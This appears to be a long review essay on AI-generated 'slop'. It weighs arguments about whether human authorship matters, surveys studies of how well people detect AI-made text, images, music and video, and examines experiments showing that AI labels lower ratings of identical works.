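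The present-day argument is about fairness. If two texts are identical, everything a reader can enjoy in one is also in the other, so marking one down for its origin looks like prejudice, much like lowering an essay's mark after learning the student's name. MINT Research cites the writer D'Isa, who argues that mediocrity has always been the norm in culture and that stricter standards for machines reflect cultural anxiety. Human origin does not guarantee quality. In *AI slop* (2026), on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin describes a 400-page novel whose author proudly advertised that he had used no AI, and whose first two pages were overwritten and banal.

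Effort does not guarantee quality. In *What is AI slop?*, Furze (2026) describes polling people on LinkedIn, where one commenter pointed out that days of hard writing can still end up in the trash. De Fine Licht argues in *AI Workslop* that a colleague who sends inadequate AI-generated work has not necessarily withheld effort.

But the charge of prejudice holds only if origin is irrelevant, which the two sides dispute. Race officials who disqualify a marathon runner for cycling part of the route are not prejudiced, even if her finishing time matches that of someone who ran the whole way. Origin is also evidence about things readers can't see on the page. Suppose a doctor checked one of two identical paragraphs about a drug's side effects and nobody checked the other. They are equally true, but a reader who can't verify the facts has good reason to rely on the one the doctor checked.

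Marking down AI use can also penalise people who need help with writing more than with thinking. Cable works in a university's AI team and is not a native English speaker. She drafted her article by hand, had ChatGPT transcribe it without changing her wording, and approved or rejected each copy-editing suggestion. She also asked it to criticise her reasoning and occasionally to suggest a clearer sentence. Yet she expects readers who notice a phrase typical of AI may doubt she wrote the article.

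Cable's case is a strong defence of AI-assisted content, because the help removed a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of her ideas. It is a much weaker defence of text that a model produced from a one-line request. Cable also does not think that only the work matters. She deliberately left imperfections in the article to signal human thinking, and she insists that a person must be responsible for the quality and truth of AI-generated content.

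### "Slop" as a social judgement

Some definitions of slop focus on the work itself, and others on the conduct of the person who sends it. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster defines it by low quality, large quantity and the use of AI. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped to popularise the word in 2024, used it for content that somebody generated mindlessly and thrust upon people who hadn't asked for it. On his definition, a competent report can be slop if the sender never read it. The novelist Cory Doctorow, whom MINT Research also cites, likewise objects to the sending, because strangers must then do the checking that the sender skipped.

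In *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, So and Long (2026) turned this idea into a research framework. They argue that an item's value or harm depends on who makes it, who engages with it and why, rather than on its innate properties.

In *Why Slop Matters*, an earlier defence of slop, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that people collectively want more content than humans can supply. Their example is a child who would love a video of his father dancing in his underwear. The father won't do it, but a model can generate the video. They also suggest that critics may come to appreciate slop, as some came to appreciate kitsch, the low-quality, formulaic art that earlier critics despised.

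In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that the video is a poor example of slop. Kommers and colleagues define slop as mass-producible and lacking communicative intent, but this child is making a private joke about someone he knows well. Nishal and colleagues add that kitsch gained respect because audiences shared and discussed it over many years, which is hard to do with videos made for one viewer. Even if critics were wrong about some low culture, that doesn't make spam valuable. They also complain that nobody in the example asks the father.

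Ordinary users disagree about slop as well. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found complaints about defects and cluttered feeds, but 68 of the 80 mentions of slop as entertainment concerned enjoyment. Some people called it a guilty pleasure, and others tried to distinguish the AI-made content they liked from "slop". This is consistent with people using the word to judge a work's place in their lives as well as its quality.

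If So and Long are right, the view that only the work matters is mistaken, because the same file can be a nuisance in one setting and welcome in another. They only partly support the view that it matters who made a work, because the maker is one part of the setting, alongside the audience and the purpose. They also reject the common response of treating AI-generated content as pollution to filter out.

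### A condolence letter and a bus timetable

Suppose a machine has written a bus timetable and a condolence letter, both faultless. Koestler's view is nearly right for the timetable. Passengers want to know when the bus leaves, and they don't admire the timetable as a feat or look for a bond with whoever wrote it. They do need somebody to answer for it if the 8:15 never comes, but the bus company can do that whether a clerk or a program wrote it.

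The condolence letter is different because the widow already knows almost everything in it. She knows that her husband has died and that people are sorry. The new information is that a particular friend thought about her and took care over what to say. If the friend typed a one-line request and signed the result unread, she has been misled about both. Koestler could answer that the words are still as comforting. But then they should comfort her just as much if a stranger had written them to another widow and the letter had reached her by mistake, and they plainly wouldn't.

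People have long sent printed sympathy cards with verses written by strangers, and few recipients feel cheated. Recipients know the sender didn't write the verse, and the sender still chose, signed and posted the card. A friend who writes in his second language and has a model correct his grammar doesn't mislead anyone about his feelings either. The worth of a personal message therefore depends less on who wrote each sentence than on whether the sender meant it and did roughly what the reader believes he did.

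*The Mind in the Object*, an experimental paper, offers some evidence for this contrast. The researchers varied whether an object's symbolic content came from a person or from software, and whether the object was handmade or machine-made. Their proposed explanation, that people value an object as the expression of a human mind, held for symbolic objects but not for functional or purely decorative ones.

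Most published work falls between a personal letter, where it matters who the writer is, and a timetable, where it does not. A reader may consult a travel article for ferry times or to learn what the crossing was like for the author. AI can supply the ferry times, but it can only imitate an account of the experience because it never made the crossing.

### What each view predicts

Both views concern what people ought to value, so no survey can refute either. If readers rate a poem lower after seeing an AI label, Dutton could call the change a proper correction and Koestler could call it snobbery. But researchers can test whether either view also describes how readers actually think.

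If readers care about who made a work, an honest AI label should lower their opinion of an identical work, and lower it more for a poem than for a set of instructions. If they care only about the work, the label should affect them only as a hint about quality, until they have judged the text. Two early results fit the idea that a text's purpose matters. Readers rated identical creative writing as less authentic and enjoyable when they thought AI had helped, according to University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports almost no effect for a nutrition text, though most readers seem to have missed the label.

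The views also differ on what happens when a reader suspects that a machine made an unlabelled work. If achievement matters, a false suspicion should harm a human author even when the reader thinks the text is excellent, and drafts showing how she wrote it should repair the damage. If it matters that somebody means the words, a signed promise to answer for them should also help, even if the author used AI. If only the work matters, suspicion should do no harm once the reader has judged the text.

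If machines can match human quality and buyers care only about the work, the price of human-made works should fall towards the cost of machine-made ones, which is close to zero. In the lemons example, a machine-made work would then also be worth 10, and readers would lose nothing when the human authors left. If buyers care about the maker, human-made works should keep a premium wherever buyers can verify who made them, and the premium should be largest for works that readers value as personal expression.

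Even a lasting premium for human-made work would not show that buyers admire human achievement. Mined diamonds cost much more than laboratory-grown ones with the same chemical structure, although nobody made the mined ones. The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues that the art market's standard of authenticity is often arbitrary, and ultimately a fiction its participants agree on. Buyers could come to treat "made by a person" in the same way, and the premium would then last only as long as they kept agreeing.

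## Whether people can tell machine-made work from human work

The lemons argument assumes that readers cannot tell whether a person or a machine made a work. Researchers have tested this since before ChatGPT, usually by showing people human and AI-generated works and asking which is which. If there are equal numbers of each, someone who guesses will be right about half the time. Most people do only a little better, but a few do very well.

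### The early tests

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written the text 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for right answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right improved their accuracy.

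The participants agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, so they must have relied on some of the same misleading cues. They took first-person words and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but both were just as common in AI-generated profiles. They also associated long words and grammatical mistakes with machines, although both were more common in human writing. Repetition and nonsense were better clues. A separate group of readers marked those faults without judging authorship, and a simple rule based on their marks identified the source 58.8% of the time.

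The false cues were predictable, so the researchers could exploit them. They selected AI-generated profiles that matched people's idea of human writing. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people actually wrote.

Poetry produced a similar reversal. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, asked non-experts to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they took the imitations for human work more often than the real poems. According to the researchers, quoted in PsyPost, non-experts liked the imitations because they were easier to understand, and mistook the complexity of the real poems for machine incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the quality of the imitations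 in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). More practised readers may do better at telling the two apart. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recent studies, includes one in which two expert poets both identified the AI-generated poem, though two people are too few to prove much.

In the summer of 2022, Frank, Herbert and colleagues tested whether 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China could tell machine-made from human-made portraits, recorded speech or news articles (*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, 2023). Average accuracy was below 50% for portraits and never above 60% for speech or text. In all three countries, people thought that most of what they saw or heard was human-made, although half of it was machine-made.

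### Text from newer models

Text has become no easier to judge. The studies that Ramos reviewed all date from 2025 and 2026, and only two of their 24 accuracy figures for text were clearly above chance. One came from Hungarian readers of short narratives, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from an experiment in which 21 women chatted with a partner that could be a person or a chatbot. Those who had been warned about the chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. The experiment was very small, but it suggests that a warning helps people tell the difference, and readers rarely get one outside a laboratory.

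The review somewhat understates how well people can tell machine-made work from human work. Ramos based each study's margin of error on the number of judges rather than the number of judgments, and many studies had fewer than 20 judges. As a result, even a score of 67%, which six runners and coaches achieved when judging training plans, could be indistinguishable from guessing. In the studies of personal statements and academic writing, accuracy averaged 58%.

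Most tests use text that a model wrote in full. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) instead studied AI-assisted content in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They had two models polish six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, then showed 214 people a selection of polished and original posts. Participants were right in 49% of their answers, wrong in 38%, and said they didn't know in the rest.

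Participants called 43% of the polished posts AI-written, compared with 22% of the originals, so they could partly tell them apart. Their overall score was low enough to look like guessing because three-quarters of the posts were polished and they tended to assume a human writer when in doubt. Telling the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to spot.

Judging how much AI a writer used is even harder. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters were given texts with five levels of AI involvement, from none to complete. They classified 19% of the texts correctly, and only 10% of those that a model had written from scratch.

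### Readers who recognise AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found an exception among people who often use language models for writing. They paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, half from publications such as *National Geographic* and half written by language models to the same titles. Four readers who did not use language models for writing judged the first 60 articles. They labelled 57% of the AI-generated articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-generated, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often wrote or edited with such models labelled 93% of the AI-generated articles and 4% of the human ones as AI-generated. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

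The experts had learned which signs to look for. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, often naming words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". In 36% they mentioned sentence structures such as "not only ... but also" and examples that always come in threes. They also noticed flawless grammar, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which every speaker sounds the same. One expert looked at people's names, which were a good clue at the time because 63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o included someone called Emily or Sarah.

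The other readers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) lists polish, personal voice and concrete detail among the commonly used cues that can mislead readers.

Experienced readers can still misjudge text. One of the five experts, who took slang and contractions as signs of human writing, caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, and none once the researchers had told the model to disguise its style. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Neither failure showed in the majority vote. The researchers also chose the experts partly by result. They found one excellent reader, then recruited four more with similar habits, all of whom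 did well. The study therefore shows that some frequent users have the skill, but not how many.

It is also unclear how to teach the skill quickly. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training in earlier studies raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that automatic detectors catch about 97% of fully AI-generated texts with almost no false alarms. Newer AI text therefore still differs from human text, but software may detect differences that even an experienced reader can't see.

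### Pictures

Results for pictures vary more. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants saw one portrait at a time, either a photograph or an image from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. The 1,667 participants recognised about 86% of the photographs and 85% of the AI-generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Most said they looked for a painting-like appearance or odd texture. More confident participants tended to be more accurate.

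Other researchers have found much lower scores. In one study that Ramos reviewed, people identified 64% of AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. In another, people did worse than chance on faces. The average therefore depends heavily on which generators the researchers include. According to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, people's ability to detect AI-generated images keeps changing because generators improve while viewers learn new cues.

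*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the largest of these tests, an art quiz that the blog Astral Codex Ten posted in 2024. The quiz showed 24 human works, from fifteenth-century panels to digital illustrations, and 26 AI-generated pictures, which the blogger had screened for obvious faults such as malformed hands. The median score among 11,123 respondents was 60%. Respondents judged 63% of the human works and 42% of the AI-generated pictures to be human-made.

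### Why people credit their favourites to a human

The quiz also asked respondents to name their favourite picture, and 9,152 people named one that they had judged. They thought their favourite was human-made 77% of the time, while people who had not chosen the same pictures thought so 55% of the time. To measure the link more exactly, Chen and colleagues used the equation

*judged human* = *b* × *favourite* + *person* + *picture* + *error*.

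Respondents were an estimated 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how readily each respondent calls pictures human-made and how human-made each picture looks to everyone. The effect was positive for each of the 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-generated favourites as for human ones. Recognising famous paintings cannot explain it, because it was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before.

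The link was strongest among people who disliked AI art. Of the 1,106 respondents with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. These critics believed that a person had made 80% of their AI-generated favourites, while the admirers believed this of 56% of theirs. Overall, 37% of the critics chose an AI-generated favourite and credited it to a human, even though their overall accuracy of 64% was the best of any opinion group. They tended to choose AI-generated pictures that looked human-made to everyone, but even with the same favourite, they were 9 percentage points more likely than admirers to believe a person had made it.

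Chen and colleagues consider four explanations. People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it. That would explain why the link was weaker among admirers of AI art (17 points) than among its critics (25 points). Respondents also named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen from the ones they had already called human-made.

Enjoyment could also influence judgments of authorship, if people treat it as evidence that somebody with something to express made the work. This would explain why a sizeable link remained even among admirers of AI art. A few respondents gave this kind of reason, writing for instance that a picture seemed to have artistic vision. But fewer than 2% of the written explanations mentioned beauty, emotion or similar merits, so most people either reasoned differently or did not report this reasoning.

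Alternatively, something about a picture, such as seeming intentional, may make a viewer both like it and think a person made it. Or people may want their answers to be consistent.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Porter and Machery's second experiment to see whether the order of the questions mattered. In that experiment, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to answer "human". This misled them because they rated the AI-generated poems higher. They judged 61% of the AI-generated poems to be human-written, compared with 55% of the poems people had written.

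The link therefore does not depend on naming a favourite last, although readers may have formed a belief about the author before they rated the work. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to change how much people enjoy a work without changing the work itself. Chen and colleagues suggest reminding people of an irrelevant source of their pleasure, such as background music. If people were treating pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link.

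The respondents were volunteers from one blog's readership, and the pictures were deliberately difficult, so the link may be stronger or weaker with other people or pictures. Whatever causes the link, people will often assume that a human made an unlabelled AI-generated work they love, and they are more likely to suspect AI when a human work doesn't move them.

### Music, voices and video

Listeners find AI-generated music hard to identify unless they can compare similar songs. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that users of the AI music service Suno had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from before such services existed. When the 308 listeners picked one song as AI-generated, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, no better than guessing, and 66% of the time for pairs that sounded alike. They could also answer "both",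 "neither" or "cannot say", which were always wrong, so only about a third of all answers were correct. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services.

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of music streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one such track. The figures cover different groups, and the second relies on Deezer's own detection software. A single track in a long playlist is also easy to overlook, so the gap does not show that people listened closely and were fooled.

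AI-generated voices seem easier to detect. In all three studies of speech in Ramos's review, listeners did better than chance, and Korean listeners were right 75% of the time. Ramos suggests that people recognize AI-generated voices by small flaws in timing and pitch.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test using video. In November 2025, the researchers showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was AI-generated 62.5% of the time. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated how they ranked against other people by 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of individual answers tended to call clips human-made and were more willing to share them.

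How a video is generated also affects whether people recognise it as AI-generated. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description. They judged 64% of real clips to be real, but only 48% of real nature clips. Viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time across all the clips, so their suspicion was mainly about nature footage. Sarfraz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that viewers lean towards suspecting AI.

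*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 40 people who watched 80 clips. Their gaze followed similar patterns whether a clip was real or AI-generated, but they studied a clip more thoroughly when they went on to judge it real.

### How often a suspicion is right

How often a reader is right to suspect that a work is AI-generated depends on how common such works are as well as on the reader's accuracy, as with a detector's flags. Suppose that 24% of works are AI-generated, roughly the share of web pages that Visokay and colleagues classed as AI-generated or AI-edited. Suppose also that a reader correctly judges 60% of AI-generated works and 60% of human works. The 60% is an assumption for illustration, though it is close to the results for pictures and video.

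Of 1,000 works, 240 are then AI-generated, and the reader correctly suspects 144 of them. The other 760 are human, and the reader wrongly suspects 304. Only 144 of the 448 suspicions, or 32%, are right, so two in three fall on human work. With *q* for the base rate and *a* for the accuracy, the share of suspicions that are right is

*q* × *a* / (*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*)).

A reader's judgment is weak evidence of whether a work is AI-generated. The chance that it is starts at 24%, rises to 32% if the reader suspects AI, and falls only to 17% if the reader decides that a human made it. If only 9% of works were AI-generated, as in American newspapers, just 13% of readers' suspicions would be right.

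The table repeats the calculation with the error rates from several tests, assuming in each case that 24% of works are AI-generated or AI-edited.

| Test | AI works called AI | Human works called AI | Suspicions that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, frequent AI users (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 4% | 88% |
| Portraits (*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*) | 85% | 14% | 65% |
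| Polished LinkedIn posts (Joos and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 38% |
| Art (Chen and colleagues) | 58% | 37% | 33% |
| Video (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 36% | 33% |
| Articles, other readers (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 26% |
| Poems (Porter and Machery) | 39% | 45% | 21% |

The LinkedIn readers missed more AI work than the art viewers did, but their suspicions would be right more often because they less often mistook human work for AI work. Poems that readers suspected were AI-generated would be slightly less likely to be so than poems they believed were human.

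These figures may not carry over to ordinary reading, where people aren't asked to judge whether each text is machine-made. They may suspect a work only when something strikes them as odd, and those suspicions could be more or less accurate than their answers in a test. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines accusations of AI use in Amazon book reviews, but leaves open whether the reviewers were right. Most of the tests also used models that newer ones have since replaced.

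To settle the question, researchers would need to place works of known origin, including some from current models, in a real feed or bookshop, in the proportions people normally encounter there. They could then record which works people suspect without being prompted, and report the AI works people miss separately from the human works they wrongly suspect. They would also need to report results for frequent AI users separately from everyone else's, because an average across both groups would not accurately describe either one.

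## Whether believing a machine made a work lowers its worth

Most people cannot reliably tell machine-made work from human work, so their opinion of a work may depend more on who they think made it than on who did. To measure the effect of that belief, researchers show everyone the same work but randomly assign each participant a label naming its maker. Apart from luck, any gap between the groups' average ratings comes from the label. A drop in ratings under an AI label is a disclosure penalty. The method requires deceiving at least one group with a false label, and it cannot show whether machines write as well as people.

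The method predates generative AI. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) describes a 1991 experiment in which readers found identical metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet had written them than when they thought a computer program had. The poet's fame may explain part of that gap, and some newer experiments have the same problem.

### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

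The most extensive evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), in which Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. They preregistered each experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. Between March 2023 and June 2024, participants read a poem or a short piece of prose, nearly always written by ChatGPT, and rated qualities such as its creativity or appeal. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written it and others that a person had. They usually described that person only as "a participant in a prior study", so fame can hardly explain a preference for the human author.

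The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations and reports a significant fall in 14 of the 16 experiments. This effect is easy to miss in any one reader. If two people read a story, one under each label, the person who sees the human label will give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

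*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a project in which researchers repeatedly tried to make the penalty disappear. They compared poems with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and stories about people with stories about animals, aliens and robots. They asked some of 3,590 participants to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence and objective quality. They also had people read articles about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities before judging a text. None of this reliably changed the penalty. In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a face made the penalty larger, but two repetitions found no such effect.

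Crediting a person as well as the machine did not improve ratings either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read short stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022, so poor machine prose could not explain lower ratings. Ratings fell by 0.39 points when a story was labelled as written by an AI model, and by the same amount when it was labelled as written by a person using one. An author who discloses a little AI help may therefore be marked down as much as one who publishes raw output. But readers were not told how much the model had done, so they could assume it had done nearly everything. A label such as "AI corrected the grammar" might lower ratings much less.

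The same researchers reached a milder conclusion in their first paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023). They asked 1,383 people to rate factual and fictional stories about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance and the Mona Lisa, and the AI label made no meaningful difference. In a second study, 1,342 people rated poems about regret, memory and impermanence. There the label lowered ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, mostly for poems in the first person. The researchers inferred that readers object to AI mainly when it imitates human experience.

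The later experiments contradicted that interpretation, because the AI label also lowered ratings of stories about aliens and first-person narration made no consistent difference. The poem study became the first of the 16. The story study became a pilot, which the researchers left out of their combined estimate because half of its texts were non-fiction, though including it hardly changes the result. The story study's null result is unlikely to be due to chance, since an experiment with almost 700 readers per label would nearly always detect an effect of 0.24 SD. The researchers suggest three possible reasons why a later experiment with stories gave different results from the poem study: stories are a different kind of text from abstract poems, GPT-4 wrote better than the earlier model, and the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off. They did not test these explanations directly.

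### A small study that found no penalty

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, appear to contradict these results. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summery stories of about 200 words each and showed each participant one. The story came with a label crediting "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", a label crediting Claude, or no label. Among the 254 people in the final analysis, the label made no reliable difference to ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or to willingness to recommend the story.

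The experiment was too small to rule out a 6% penalty. On a seven-point scale, the four ratings averaged 4.72 under the human label and 4.52 under the AI label, a fall of about 4%. How far luck could have shifted that difference depends on the number of readers and on how much they disagreed. There were 77 readers with the human label, whose ratings had an SD of 1.28, and 83 with the AI label, whose ratings had an SD of 1.54. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance shift, is therefore

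√(1.28² / 77 + 1.54² / 83) ≈ 0.22 points.

The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.64 points (14%) to a rise of 0.24 points (5%). A 6.2% penalty would be 0.29 points, well inside that range. An experiment of this size would detect a penalty that small only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 370 readers per label. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

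Their exclusions also complicate the comparison. They dropped 43 of the original 300 participants for not remembering which author line they had seen, and this was most common among people who read one of the stories under the human label. Perhaps some of those readers had noticed that it sounded machine-written. The forgetting also suggests that many readers would overlook a label on an ordinary web page.

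### Effort and authenticity

Todasco and Cesare's participants guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes of work when it was labeled as human and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI, on an average that limits the influence of extreme guesses. Psychologists have proposed that people use effort as a rough guide to quality, and readers who guessed a longer time did enjoy the story more, under either label.

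However, if believing that a story took more effort strongly increased enjoyment, a 23-fold difference should have produced a clear gap in ratings. For one of the two stories, readers enjoyed the AI-labelled version very slightly more. Admiration for a machine that works so fast, for example, may have cancelled the effect. Or the influence may run the other way, so that people who enjoy a story assume it took longer to write, much as people in the art quiz tended to credit their favourite pictures to a human. Todasco and Cesare propose settling this by varying how much effort participants are told a story took.

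Raj and colleagues favour lost authenticity as the explanation for the penalty. In eight of their experiments, readers also rated how authentic the writing seemed, and the AI label lowered those ratings too. The researchers then estimated how much of the penalty remained among readers who found the text equally authentic. The total effect was −0.327, of which −0.292 went through authenticity. The remaining −0.034 could be due to chance. By this calculation, lost authenticity accounts for about nine-tenths of the penalty.

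The calculation does not prove that authenticity is the cause. Readers rated a story's authenticity and its appeal in the same sitting, so someone who found a story dull may also have called it inauthentic. In one experiment, adjusting for perceived effort, meaningfulness or emotional response also removed the label's effect. Authenticity stands out because adjusting for it removed the effect every time the researchers measured it. To show that authenticity matters in its own right, they would have to change how authentic a text seems while keeping the stated author the same.

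### Choosing between two texts

Readers who compare texts side by side respond to labels in a similar way. Haverals and Martin used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in each style. 556 people and, separately, 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched a style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and others saw swapped labels.

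| Labels shown | People who chose the AI text | AI judges' choices of the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin define bias as the difference between the last two rows, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI judges. These figures can't be compared directly with the 6.2%, because swapping the labels moves the human label from one text to the other, and both changes push the choice in the same direction. On a standardised scale, the effect for people is 0.28, close to the 0.24 of the 16 experiments.

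Some of the 13.7 points may reflect Queneau's reputation, because the labels that credited a human also named him, and he is a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they repeated the test with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they gave these labels only to AI judges.

The AI judges also had to explain their choices, and their standards changed with the labels. They chose GPT-4's Cockney version 23% of the time under true labels and 90% under swapped ones. They treated Queneau's phonetic spelling, in Barbara Wright's translation, as commitment to the accent when it was labelled human and as caricature when it was labelled AI. People were more consistent when they could check a rule. In an exercise that bans the letter "e", GPT-4 used it nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose its version when it was labelled human, compared with 12 of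 31 when it was correctly labelled AI.

Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn the bias from human writing and from training that rewards agreement with people. Newer evidence suggests that the bias depends on how much of the work the AI is said to have done. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of research papers did not significantly lower their ratings when authors disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, but all of them did when the disclosure named an AI as the author.

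### Paintings and music

Researchers found the same pattern in other arts before most of the writing experiments. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, Bellaiche's group found that participants judged the same paintings less likeable, beautiful, profound and valuable when they were labelled as AI-made, and Shank's group found that AI labels made music less appealing.

De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* combines experiments published between 2017 and September 2024. Believing that AI made a work had a small negative effect on what viewers perceived, such as colour and brightness, and on their emotional responses and liking. The effect was moderate for judgments that depend on knowledge and meaning. This makes sense if a label mainly changes what viewers think a picture expresses or how much skill it took. Results varied so much between studies that De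 Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art. According to PsyPost, the bias was stronger online, and a follow-up in galleries and museums was due to begin in late 2026.

Recent studies of music have had similar results. In a thesis, Rego (2026) found that listeners rated identical songs higher under a "Human-made" label, though the results differed between genres. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research at Stanford and Reed College on the stories that people imagine while listening. People imagined fewer and less engaging stories when a piece was labeled as AI, whoever had composed it. The researchers think that the label makes listeners stop looking for a composer's intentions. If so, it changes how people experience the music as well as how they rate it, and Koestler's claim that an identical work offers identical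 pleasure would be wrong about how people listen.

### Marking machines down or people up

A gap in ratings between the two labels could mean that people mark down machine work, mark up human work, or both. Adding an unlabelled group may not show which, because people make their own assumptions about who or what made an unlabelled work. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers who saw no label guessed that the story had taken 75 minutes to write, so most of them probably had a human writer in mind. Yet they gave it the lowest average rating, 4.37, though the differences between groups could be chance. Removing the label also removed the author's name, and readers may like to know who is speaking.

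*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) gives evidence from six experiments with 2,965 people that people value art less when they believe AI made it. In one experiment, 415 participants rated 28 images. Those who saw AI labels rated the images as less skilful and less expensive than those who saw no labels did. A third group, told only that some images were by people and some by AI, also rated the images as less skilful than the unlabelled group did, by a similar margin. Doubt about origin alone can therefore reduce the credit human artists receive, which is consistent with the lemons argument. But the doubt barely affected the images' estimated price and did not make people less willing to call them art.

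The same researchers found that AI labels can also raise people's ratings of work labelled as human-made. Participants saw two paintings in turn. When the second was labelled as human-made, they judged it more creative if the first had an AI label than if the first had a human one. Human artists can therefore benefit from having their work shown beside AI work, provided that viewers know which is which.

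Comparing works labelled as human-made and AI-made also makes the penalty larger. When 119 people rated a mixture of images with human and AI labels, they rated those labelled as AI 0.51 standard deviations lower overall. When each person saw only one kind of label, the AI label no longer clearly affected ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity, though it still lowered estimates of skill and price. Experiments that show everyone both labels probably overstate the penalty when a reader sees a single labelled article.

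### Genre, stakes and attitudes

Studies that compare kinds of writing have mixed results on whether the penalty is larger for personal or creative writing than for practical information. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports that, across 990 evaluations, ratings fell most for social and interpersonal writing, although the ratings concern the writer's character more than the text. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* found no such pattern. Its 1,641 participants read human-written news, travel advice, health information or jokes, credited to a person, a person with AI help, or an AI.

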